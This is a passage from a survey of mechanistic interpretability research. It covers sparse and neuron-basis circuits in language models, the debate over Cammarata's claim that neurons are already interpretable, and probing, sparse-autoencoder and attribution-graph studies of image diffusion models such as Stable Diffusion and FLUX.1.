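Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even their graphs capture only part of the computation. The success rate also doesn't measure how much of the model the method can explain, because the researchers picked the prompts and favoured short ones with a definite question behind them.

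### Training a model that is easier to read

Transcoders only approximate the model they describe. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a language model whose own parts are simple enough to study directly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero throughout training. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a researcher can follow them all.

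The researchers wrote 20 small tasks about Python code and, for each, removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a much later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The model could still do the task with only this circuit left, and it failed when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections.

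Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally accurately. They are about as complete an explanation as anyone has given of a behaviour in a language model, since the parts, the connections and the tests all fit on a page. But the models were tiny, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping larger ones readable. They estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of equal ability. Their results show that a transformer can be legible, but developers do not train commercial models to be sparse. Gao and colleagues also tried linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but those results are preliminary.

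### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

An ordinary model may not need this special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons partly because they had measured them in the wrong place.

Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used a feed-forward layer's outputs, each of which sums contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations from before that sum, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

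The researchers tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has", even though another noun is closer to the verb. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to rank the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb. They kept the top neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

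They measured the circuit's faithfulness by setting every neuron outside it to its average activation and checking how much of the model's preference survived:

$\text{faithfulness} = \dfrac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$

Here $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. The three versions are the model with only the circuit's neurons intact, the model with no neurons intact, and the full model. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with every neuron ablated and 3.8 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates only the circuit. It should be close to zero, because otherwise neurons outside the circuit can also do the task.

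Measuring before the sum made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still did slightly worse than sparse autoencoders until a better way of estimating influence closed the gap. The usual method moves each activation gradually from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages the gradients along the way. The new method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model, much as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons.

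The scores come from the original model, so they don't depend on a transcoder's approximation. But the ablations affect only the feed-forward neurons and leave attention working normally. In a sentence about secretaries near cars, attention presumably carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb, so the 200 neurons are enough only in combination with the attention heads.

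Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. A similar intermediate step thus appeared under two methods with different units, applied to models from different companies, so it is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

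Results on hand-picked behaviours, such as grammar and capital cities, can't show how common small circuits are. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours beforehand. It found thousands of groups, which handle things like fixed phrases, copying, agreement and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of prompts held back for testing, a group of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient by the study's criteria within at least one layer. A group can pass in one layer while the rest of the computation remains unexplained, so this is well short of a map of the model. But few studies in this literature measure how often their results hold on prompts that weren't used in the search.

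### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

The boldest recent case for reverse engineering is Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata, who was among the first to describe superposition, argues that the field misread the original evidence for it and that most neurons are understandable as they are. He calls this a working hypothesis.

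If superposition were the cause, a neuron would group things almost arbitrarily, and researchers would have to untangle the features before they could study anything. Cammarata proposes instead that a network with too few neurons groups related things more coarsely. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger network might have several for particular kinds of car.

He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. Looking again for a common feature in images he had seen hundreds of times, he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, while round shapes suppress it.

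The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody who thought the neuron detected a mixture of cats and cars would have predicted it. But according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata qualified the claim in a revision of 30 October, writing that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying common feature. Experiments could measure how much of the response comes from the shape alone, for instance by comparing bare V shapes with pictures of cats and cars edited to have rounder outlines.

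The other example from *Zoom In* was the car detector that seemed to spread into dog neurons. Researchers had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves the car from that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, and researchers had attributed this to superposition, in which a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other developers had since introduced to help deep networks learn. By his account, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes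 and found all of them broadly interpretable. The retraining is probably his best evidence against superposition as the cause in that network, because a network of the same size trained on the same images should have had the same shortage of neurons.

It doesn't refute superposition in general. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did store five features in two dimensions, and a language model has to represent far more than an image classifier with a fixed list of labels.

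### Recursive generalization and the audit of Qwen3-32B

Many language-model neurons still look like mixtures, and Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron develops new triggers from its existing ones, and these can lead to further triggers. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers would seem unrelated to someone who looked only at the finished neuron and hadn't followed how one led to the other during training.

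Other neurons seem to mix unrelated functions only because the tools used to study them are poor. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have some unrelated functions, but it was often predicting that "boat" would come next, and the software had examined only the preceding text. According to an extract from the essay that the AI blogger thezvi reproduces, a neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded strings from web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words when decoded.

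To estimate how common readable neurons are, Cammarata and his colleagues carried out a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can have a negative activation as well as a positive one, and the audit counts the two signs separately, as two "poles". It gave these estimates:

| Result | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
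| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He also warns against taking the figures too seriously, and included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. The figures depend on what an auditor regards as one thing and on how much weight the auditor gives to weak activations, which tend to be broader. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

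### Why 1.7 per cent did not become 90 per cent

News coverage compared these results with a 2023 figure from Cammarata's project at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable (about 5,200 of 307,200). thezvi points out that the two percentages are not comparable.

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and described what they had in common. It then tried to predict the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and the description scored well if the predictions matched. The Qwen3 audit tests whether a pole has one main job. A neuron could easily pass the Qwen3 test and fail the 2023 one, for example if its job is clear but GPT-4 described it badly, or if the description fits its strong activations but not its many weak ones.

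The unit of counting differs too. If a neuron's positive activations concern ships and its negative ones concern tax law, it would be one mixed case when counting by neuron but two clean cases when counting by pole. The networks also differ greatly in size, and their designs are years apart.

One later check removes the last of these differences. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The network had not changed since 2023, so the whole increase from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a looser standard. This supports his complaint about the old tools, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the standard.

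### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that standard. His team had already moved away from complete reverse engineering as its main goal. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

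The "do it yourself" neuron shows why they disagree. It developed by extending a single function, and it now responds both to a spelling and to a phrase without that spelling. Cammarata cares mainly about why things share a neuron, which seems the right question for someone studying how networks learn. But someone who wants to know what an active neuron means on a particular prompt still has to find out which of the two activated it, even with a label that covers both.

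Nanda also worries that partial readings don't provide a guarantee. In a deliberately silly example, he told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels could be correct, and the combination could still do something that neither suggests. A commenter in an online discussion of *Zoom In* similarly worried that researchers might learn to explain 95 per cent of a network's weights but miss something important in the other 5 per cent. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million feed-forward neurons, so even 2 to 4 per cent of the poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 that nobody yet understands.

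Cammarata's partial answer is that he expects understanding to compound, as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers identify limits what its neighbours can be doing. This is plausible if the unexplained neurons are scattered at random, but it would help less if they were concentrated in the computations that people most want to check. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball welcomed the essay but allowed that Cammarata might be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it means.

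### How many neurons one token needs

The technical paper that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Curt Tigges and others, appeared in November 2026. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes part of it and tests one of its claims more widely. The researchers behind the technical paper measured how many neurons a model uses at once. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few chosen blocks of neurons, called experts, and through one more expert that is always in use. At each layer they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the rest to zero, and left the other expert unchanged. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

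These sparsity figures are encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a prediction from its active neurons, but they come from a single model. inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the models grew faster than the share shrank, so the largest Gemma 3 needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

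Larger models may have neurons that are easier to label individually but need more of them for each prediction. If two neighbouring layers each have 320 active neurons, there are 102,400 possible links between them for a single token. Most of those links are probably negligible, but labels alone don't show which ones matter. Testing whether a prediction needs a neuron doesn't show whether the neuron's label is right either, because a neuron can be indispensable and still make no sense to anyone.

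### From labels to computations

A label usually describes when a neuron is active. To explain a computation, researchers also need to know what the neuron changes later in the model. In the addition example, someone could correctly label one feature "a number ending in 6" and another "a total in the nineties" without knowing how the model combines them to get 95. Auditing neurons one at a time does not provide that information. The interventions provide some of it, as do the links between neurons that Arora and colleagues calculate.

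In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about the feed-forward neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream. The stream has to carry everything that later layers might need in a few thousand numbers, so the pressure to compress is much greater there. She argues that compressing the neurons' computations as well would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need something like a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream.

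Attention needs a separate explanation, because a neuron's label doesn't show why an attention head drew information from one word rather than another. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers the feed-forward layers already fairly tractable but expects the residual stream and attention to each need a different method.

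## What a mechanistic account of a diffusion model would have to cover

Researchers can apply most of the interpretability tools developed for language models to a denoiser, since it is also a trained network with activations to probe, patch and decompose. But these tools rely on assumptions about how a model produces its output that don't hold for diffusion. These differences lead to six requirements for a mechanistic account of a diffusion model.

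### What to explain, and over how many steps

A mechanistic account first has to specify what it explains. This might be one image (why this stop sign came out red), a recurring behaviour (why stop signs usually come out red) or the whole distribution of images the model can produce. Some researchers try to explain that distribution from the training data without looking inside the network. One pass through a language model produces probabilities for the next token, so an explanation of that pass is already about a distribution. A run of a diffusion model produces one image and no such probabilities, so the distribution shows only over many runs with different starting noise. An attribution graph for one run might not apply to the next image from the same prompt.

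The account also has to cover all the denoising steps. A model that takes 50 steps with guidance runs its denoiser 100 times per image. A language model also reuses its weights for each token, but tokens stay fixed once written, so researchers can take the existing text as given and explain the next token separately. A diffusion model instead revises the whole latent at every step. Explaining step 30 from its input leaves out most of what needs explaining, because the first 29 steps produced that input and may already have determined most of the image.

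The same weights may also perform different functions at different noise levels. When Mazur and colleagues traced circuits in FLUX.1, they gave their transcoders the denoising step as an extra input. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of a model that writes text by denoising, still lists as an open question whether different components specialise in early and late steps.

### Prompt, image and an output without tokens

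A mechanistic account has to explain how the prompt and the image interact during generation. In a U-Net such as Stable Diffusion's, each image position draws information from the prompt through cross-attention. The information it draws depends partly on what the image already looks like at that position. An attribution graph that freezes attention would leave out this dependence.

In diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1, text positions also take in information from the image. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the meaning of a prompt does not simply stay with the tokens that encode it. A researcher therefore can't assume that the position of the word "white" still represents white several layers later. Language models are simpler in this respect, because later text never changes the vectors at earlier positions.

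The output is also harder to work with. Patching experiments on language models can compare the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", and attribution graphs start from one output token. A denoiser outputs thousands of continuous numbers, none of which stands for "red" or "a dog on the left". Researchers have to construct a measure, usually by running a second network on the finished picture, such as one that outlines objects or scores how well a picture fits a caption. Any mistakes the second network makes carry over into the evidence.

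### Noise, guidance, the decoder and new interventions

An account must also separate the contributions of the starting noise, the guidance and the image decoder. *DreamReader* (2026) points out that research on diffusion often studies one component in isolation. A language model samples a token only after each forward pass, so researchers can study the predicted probabilities and ignore which token was drawn. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so everything the network computes depends on it. A dog may appear on the left of an image because of the prompt, the particular noise, or the way the two combined. The decoder could also add structure.

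Guidance changes the size of an intervention's effect. The guided estimate from earlier can be rewritten as

$\hat{e} = g \, \hat{e}_{\text{with}} + (1 - g) \, \hat{e}_{\text{without}}$

Suppose an edit shifts the denoiser's output by the same amount $d$ with or without the prompt. Editing both runs shifts the guided estimate by $d$. Editing only the run with the prompt shifts it by $gd$, where $g$ is the guidance scale, and adding the edit in that run while subtracting it in the other shifts it by $(2g - 1)d$. With $g = 7.5$, the three shifts are $d$, $7.5d$ and $14d$. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that adding a feature in both runs of the image model SDXL made its effects inhibit each other, so they added it in one run and subtracted it in the other.

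Finally, an account should predict the effects of untried interventions. An attribution graph makes such predictions within a single forward pass. In a diffusion model, the edited output becomes the input to the next step, so later steps may undo or build on the edit. The graphs already predict poorly across many layers of a small language model, and an edit at the first of 50 denoising steps has to pass through far more layers.

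### Editable directions in the bottleneck

Most early findings about diffusion models concern representations. They show what information the activations contain and, in the better studies, that changing this information changes the generated image. A circuit-level account would also explain how the network computes that information and how later parts use it.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, worked with the U-Net's bottleneck, where the image grid is smallest. They could change a chosen attribute of the picture by adding a vector to the activations there, without retraining the model.

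Their method edits only half of each denoising step. In the deterministic version of sampling, a step builds the next, less noisy input from an estimate of the clean image and an estimate of the noise:

$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1} \, \hat{x}_0 + s_{t-1} \, \hat{e}$

If an edit changes the noise estimate by $\delta$, the clean estimate changes by $-(s_t / a_t)\,\delta$. When $a$ goes from 0.8 to 0.82, for example, the noise term changes by about $0.57\delta$ and the image term by about $-0.62\delta$, so the two nearly cancel. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) confirms that editing both has a negligible effect. To avoid this cancellation, Kwon and colleagues used the edited activations for the clean image and the original ones for the noise, which makes the change about 14 times larger in this example.

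The arithmetic suggests that a much stronger edit to both halves should also work, and *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports very similar pictures from such an edit. The bottleneck directions therefore don't depend on the special procedure.

Kwon and colleagues reported that directions in the bottleneck behaved linearly and stayed consistent across denoising steps. Their models were trained on narrow collections such as faces, dogs and churches, but the bottleneck has also been useful in models trained on broader collections. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that pictures in different artists' styles formed well-separated clusters in the bottleneck at all four noise levels tested. None of this work explains how the network turns a direction in the bottleneck into brushstrokes or a different face.

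### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion represents the geometry of a scene, even though it was trained on images without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. They used existing vision networks to mark the main object in each picture and estimate the depth at every point. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the model's self-attention layers, with a separate probe for each layer and step.

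The score for the object probes is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. At the last step, the probes on the enlarging half of the U-Net averaged 0.85, while the best probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached 0.30. So the probes' accuracy did not come just from the large number of activations.

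The information also appeared early, with the score reaching 0.84 by step 5, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. A probe on the image decoder scored 0.15 at that step and 0.71 at the end. For depth, the decoder probe did poorly at every step. The denoiser therefore represents much more about the scene than a simple probe can recover from the decoder, given the same latent.

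To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues kept the prompt and the starting noise fixed and tried to move the object. They shifted its outline by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in pictures 512 pixels wide, and then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline. The remaining steps ran as usual. Across 1,855 attempts, the object in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69. The original object scored 0.46 against the same outline, because a large object still overlaps its own outline after a shift of that size. A similar experiment with depth maps also worked.

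This is good evidence that the representation affects the picture, since neither the prompt nor the noise could explain the object's new position. But the edit was compared only with leaving the representation unchanged. A harder test would have compared it with an equally large change in a random direction, to show how much of the effect came from the direction the probe had found.

### When composition and style become fixed

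Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied the same version of Stable Diffusion without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on what three of the U-Net's transformer blocks add to the residual stream, using one block in the bottleneck and the closest one on either side. They collected activations at the start, middle and end of a 50-step process and trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of block and time, with and without the prompt. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features.

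To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used vision networks to outline the objects. A feature got the label "dog" if the area where it was active overlapped well enough with the outlines of dogs. This method doesn't need a language model to guess what a set of pictures has in common, but it works better for objects than for lighting or mood.

They then tried to predict the layout of new pictures from the features alone. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the positions whose active features had labels close in meaning to the noun, and compared this area with the object's outline in the finished picture. They scored the match by dividing the shared area by the total area that the two covered. At the first step, when the network's own estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable yet, the bottleneck features scored about 0.26 on average. Two regions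 of equal size that share two-fifths of their area would score about the same.

A score of 0.26 indicates a rough layout, and part of that score may reflect how images are usually composed. Skies are usually at the top, for example, so a guess based only on the prompt would also do better than chance. By the middle of the denoising process, the scores had levelled off and the layout was mostly settled.

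The interventions give stronger evidence about timing. Tinaz and colleagues tried to place an object in one quarter of the picture by raising its features in that quarter of the bottleneck and lowering them elsewhere. They tested ten objects, such as a bee, a book and a dog, and used a segmentation network to find where each object appeared. To change the style, they raised a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings across the whole picture, using 1,000 prompts. The last column measures how different the restyled picture looked from the original, where zero means identical.

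| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Visible difference after the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Random placement would succeed 25 per cent of the time, so the edits controlled position well only at the early stage. In one middle-stage example, raising the "book" features in the top left turned a teacup there into a book but left the large book where it was. Chen and colleagues also found that late edits could not move objects effectively. The two studies used different editing methods and different layers, so the early window is less likely to be an artefact of sparse autoencoders.

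The results for style are weaker. An edit counted as a success if a caption-matching network scored the picture as even slightly closer to the target style, so an edit with random effects would pass about half the time. The late edits passed 78 per cent of the time but changed little more than fine texture. Early edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. Each stage had its own autoencoder, so Tinaz and colleagues usually had to pick the early "painting" feature by how closely its labels matched those of the middle-stage feature. The early edits may therefore have failed partly because they used the wrong feature.

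The autoencoders trained on the runs with the prompt also accounted for only about 45 to 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, with 20 active features per position. The early position edits had to be very strong to work reliably. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information leaked around the edit through the U-Net's skip connections, which link its two halves directly, and through the guidance run without the prompt.

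### Do the features carry over?

Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on four of the 11 transformer blocks through which the prompt enters SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can make a picture in a single step. Without further training, the autoencoders also reconstructed activations well in a four-step process and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. After the first few steps, most of the active features stayed active from one step to the next.

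That is compatible with the sharp differences Tinaz and colleagues found between stages, because a feature can keep its meaning while its effect changes. When Surkov and colleagues edited SDXL during different parts of the process, features from a block that adds colour and texture took effect later than features from a block that shapes the composition. Finding a feature at every step therefore doesn't show that it has the same effect throughout.

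To measure the features' effects, Surkov and colleagues ran pairs of prompts from the same starting noise, such as one for a bunny and one for a pig. They then took the features that differed most between the two runs and transferred them from one run to the other. They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each. For the same amount of visible change, sparse features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than individual neurons did in every category except deleting objects, where the object often moved somewhere else instead. Sparse features also did better than copying the raw activations, but that much simpler method was highly effective too. Successful editing is therefore only modest evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own units.

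Surkov and colleagues found that editing SDXL Turbo's bottleneck had only subtle effects, and they could not say clearly what that block does. Kwon and colleagues, and later Tinaz and colleagues, changed pictures considerably by editing the bottlenecks of other models, so a part's position in a U-Net is a poor guide to its role.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) compared more architectures but did not intervene on generation. They added noise to existing photographs, ran them through several models with an empty prompt and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, averaged over each photograph. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, features from the bottleneck best separated broad categories such as ships and elephants, while features from a layer in the enlarging half better separated breeds of cat and dog. A small classifier trained on that layer identified the breed 88.6 per cent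 of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the bottleneck.

The middle of a diffusion transformer also gave 88.6 per cent, but its activations showed much less sign of where things were in the picture. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts to appear in transformers because the training objective is the same. Kim and colleagues' results support this for the content of the concepts, but give some reason to doubt that researchers could read the layout as easily from a transformer. The choice of layers may also matter a great deal, since *FairFlow* (2026) notes that recent studies agree some layers of diffusion transformers are far more important than others.

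### How far these studies meet the requirements

| Requirement | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the target | Yes, for recurring behaviours | The editing studies explain things like object position or style, but not the whole output distribution |
| Cover the denoising steps | Partly | Researchers compared steps but did not trace how features at one step produce those at the next |
| Explain how prompt and image interact | No | Chen and colleagues held the prompt fixed and Kim and colleagues left it empty; Surkov and colleagues changed it but did not trace its path |
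| Handle a continuous output | Yes, with outside help | Other networks located objects or scored the pictures |
| Separate noise, guidance and decoder | Partly | Chen and colleagues fixed the noise and probed the decoder; Surkov and colleagues adjusted for guidance |
| Predict new interventions | Partly | Features often predict what an edit will change and when it will work, but attempts to delete objects often fail |

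To meet the remaining requirements, researchers would have to follow a feature through the network. Tinaz and colleagues can make a bee appear in the bottom right of an image by strengthening the "bee" features there early in generation, but their method doesn't show which later parts of the network turn those features into wings and stripes. Surkov and colleagues conclude that explaining larger models with more steps requires methods that capture the connections between components and from one step to the next.

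## Circuits found in diffusion models

Attribution graphs can trace a feature through part of a denoiser. Mazur and colleagues built them for the image generator FLUX.1 schnell and tested them by changing features while the model generated images.

### Adapting attribution graphs to images

Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder for the text stream and another for the image stream in each of the first 16 of the 19 blocks that keep the two streams separate. Each of the 32 transcoders has 49,152 features.

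A denoiser's activations change as the noise falls, so each transcoder also receives the denoising step $t$. A small network turns $t$ into a scale and a shift for every number in the transcoder's input:

$x' = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To find out whether this was necessary, the researchers retrained the transcoders of two blocks without it. In the image stream it made almost no difference. In the text stream, the error roughly doubled in one block, and in the other the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error. This is a little surprising, since the picture changes from step to step and the prompt doesn't.

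In a model with separate text and image streams, a link in the graph can cross from text to image. A text feature adds its vector to the text stream, attention copies part of that vector to positions in the image, and a later image feature responds. Because the method freezes attention, researchers can calculate the strength of the whole route, such as the one from a feature on the words "stop sign" to an image feature for red.

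At the resolution used, the image has 1,024 positions, and one feature may be active at many of them. A graph with a separate node for each feature at each position typically has about 10,000 nodes. Mazur and colleagues therefore add up a feature's contributions over all positions $p$:

$\bar{A}_{i \to f} = \sum_p A_{(i,p) \to f}$

where $i$ is the earlier feature and $f$ is the one to be explained. This leaves about 900 nodes, and pruning cuts them to about 300. The sum can hide things, though. A feature that contributes +4 at one position and −4 at another gets a total of zero and looks irrelevant. The researchers keep a map of where each feature was active, but the map doesn't show that the contributions had opposite signs.

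In an exploratory search, Mazur and colleagues looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They then multiplied the chosen features by a fixed number during generation. A multiplier of −30 is a very strong edit, because the layer subtracts thirty times what it would normally have added for that feature. In most experiments, annotators compared each edited picture with the unedited one from the same starting noise, without knowing which edit they were judging.

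### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues first asked where an image feature gets its input at different stages of denoising. They took 20 prompts, chose an image feature for each, and built a graph at each of the four denoising steps. They later repeated this on two slower generators, FLUX.1 dev (50 steps) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (40 steps), at matching noise levels. The table gives the share of contributions that came from the text stream.

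| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| about 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| about 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| about 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

Some of this fall was inevitable, because the image is pure noise at the first step and the text is the only source of information about what to draw. An intervention gives better evidence that the timing matters. The researchers suppressed the text features for "cat" with a multiplier of −30, using 12 prompts and three starting noises for each. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of the 36 pictures (72.2 per cent). The same edit in the last two steps removed the cat from none of them.

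This result, from a different architecture and a different kind of edit, agrees with the early window for composition that Tinaz and colleagues found in a U-Net. A different late edit might still remove the cat, since this one changed only the text features and the image stream presumably already contains the cat by the third step.

The prompt loses its influence faster in some diffusion transformers than in others. The two FLUX models are almost indistinguishable at the two lowest noise levels, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 depends on the text for much longer. At the lowest noise level tested, 17.2 per cent of the contributions in Stable Diffusion 3.5 still came straight from the encoded prompt, compared with about 1 per cent in the FLUX models. The cat experiment covers only FLUX.1 schnell.

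### Turning a dog into a cat

The graph for a cat image feature contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative links. Mazur and colleagues suspected that the text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this with three starting noises and 12 scenes, each with one prompt that included a dog and another that replaced it with a cat.

| Prompt | Features changed, with multiplier | Result in 36 pictures |
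|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features (−60) | Cat gone in 32 |
| Dog | Suppressor (−60) | No cats |
| Dog | Dog features (−60) | Dog gone in 29, cat in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features (−20) and suppressor (−30) | Cat in 13 |

Removing the dog and inverting the suppressor together produced a cat in 36.1 per cent of the pictures (last row), even though both multipliers were smaller than in the separate tests. Inverting the suppressor alone never produced a cat, although it should push towards cats. Removing the dog alone almost never did, so the model doesn't simply draw a cat when it can't draw a dog.

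The smaller multipliers also complicate the comparison, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge. A multiplier of −60 may destroy too much of the animal for it to become a cat, while −20 may leave a suitable body. Running the dog features at −20 without the suppressor would have settled this. The experiment suggests that the suppressor contributes but doesn't isolate its effect.

### Making the stop sign white

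One image feature in block 10 is active on red parts of any object, and its graph shows the two competing signals behind the red stop sign. FLUX.1 makes the same kind of mistake with a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate.

For these three prompts, suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in fewer than half of the 30 pictures per prompt. When the researchers also suppressed three text features that associate objects with red, 26 to 30 pictures per prompt had the requested colour. Changing four features would be expected to have more effect than changing one, so they ran a fairer test in which every method could change the red feature and three others.

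The methods differed only in how they chose the companions, and three of them did not require a graph. The first took the text features most active on the prompt. The second took those whose activation differed most between the prompt and a neutral one, and the third took those most often active together with the red feature across 48 other prompts (co-activation). The fourth used the three companions from the graph, which the researchers had fixed beforehand. The researchers used eight prompts with 30 starting noises each, and a multiplier of −80.

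| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With companions most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With companions chosen by contrast | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With companions chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With companions from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

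The graph did better than co-activation at producing the right colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher could have done about as well without a graph by looking at which features tend to be active together. The graph's advantage, if there is one, is that it spoiled fewer objects.

That advantage is fragile in this experiment. It depends on one annotator's labels. When an AI model relabelled the pictures, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. The advantage also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The graph's companions destroyed about 33 objects in 240 pictures, and 30 of those were blue strawberries, apparently because removing a strawberry's associations with red also removes the strawberry. Mazur and colleagues had already used the same companions successfully on three of the eight prompts.

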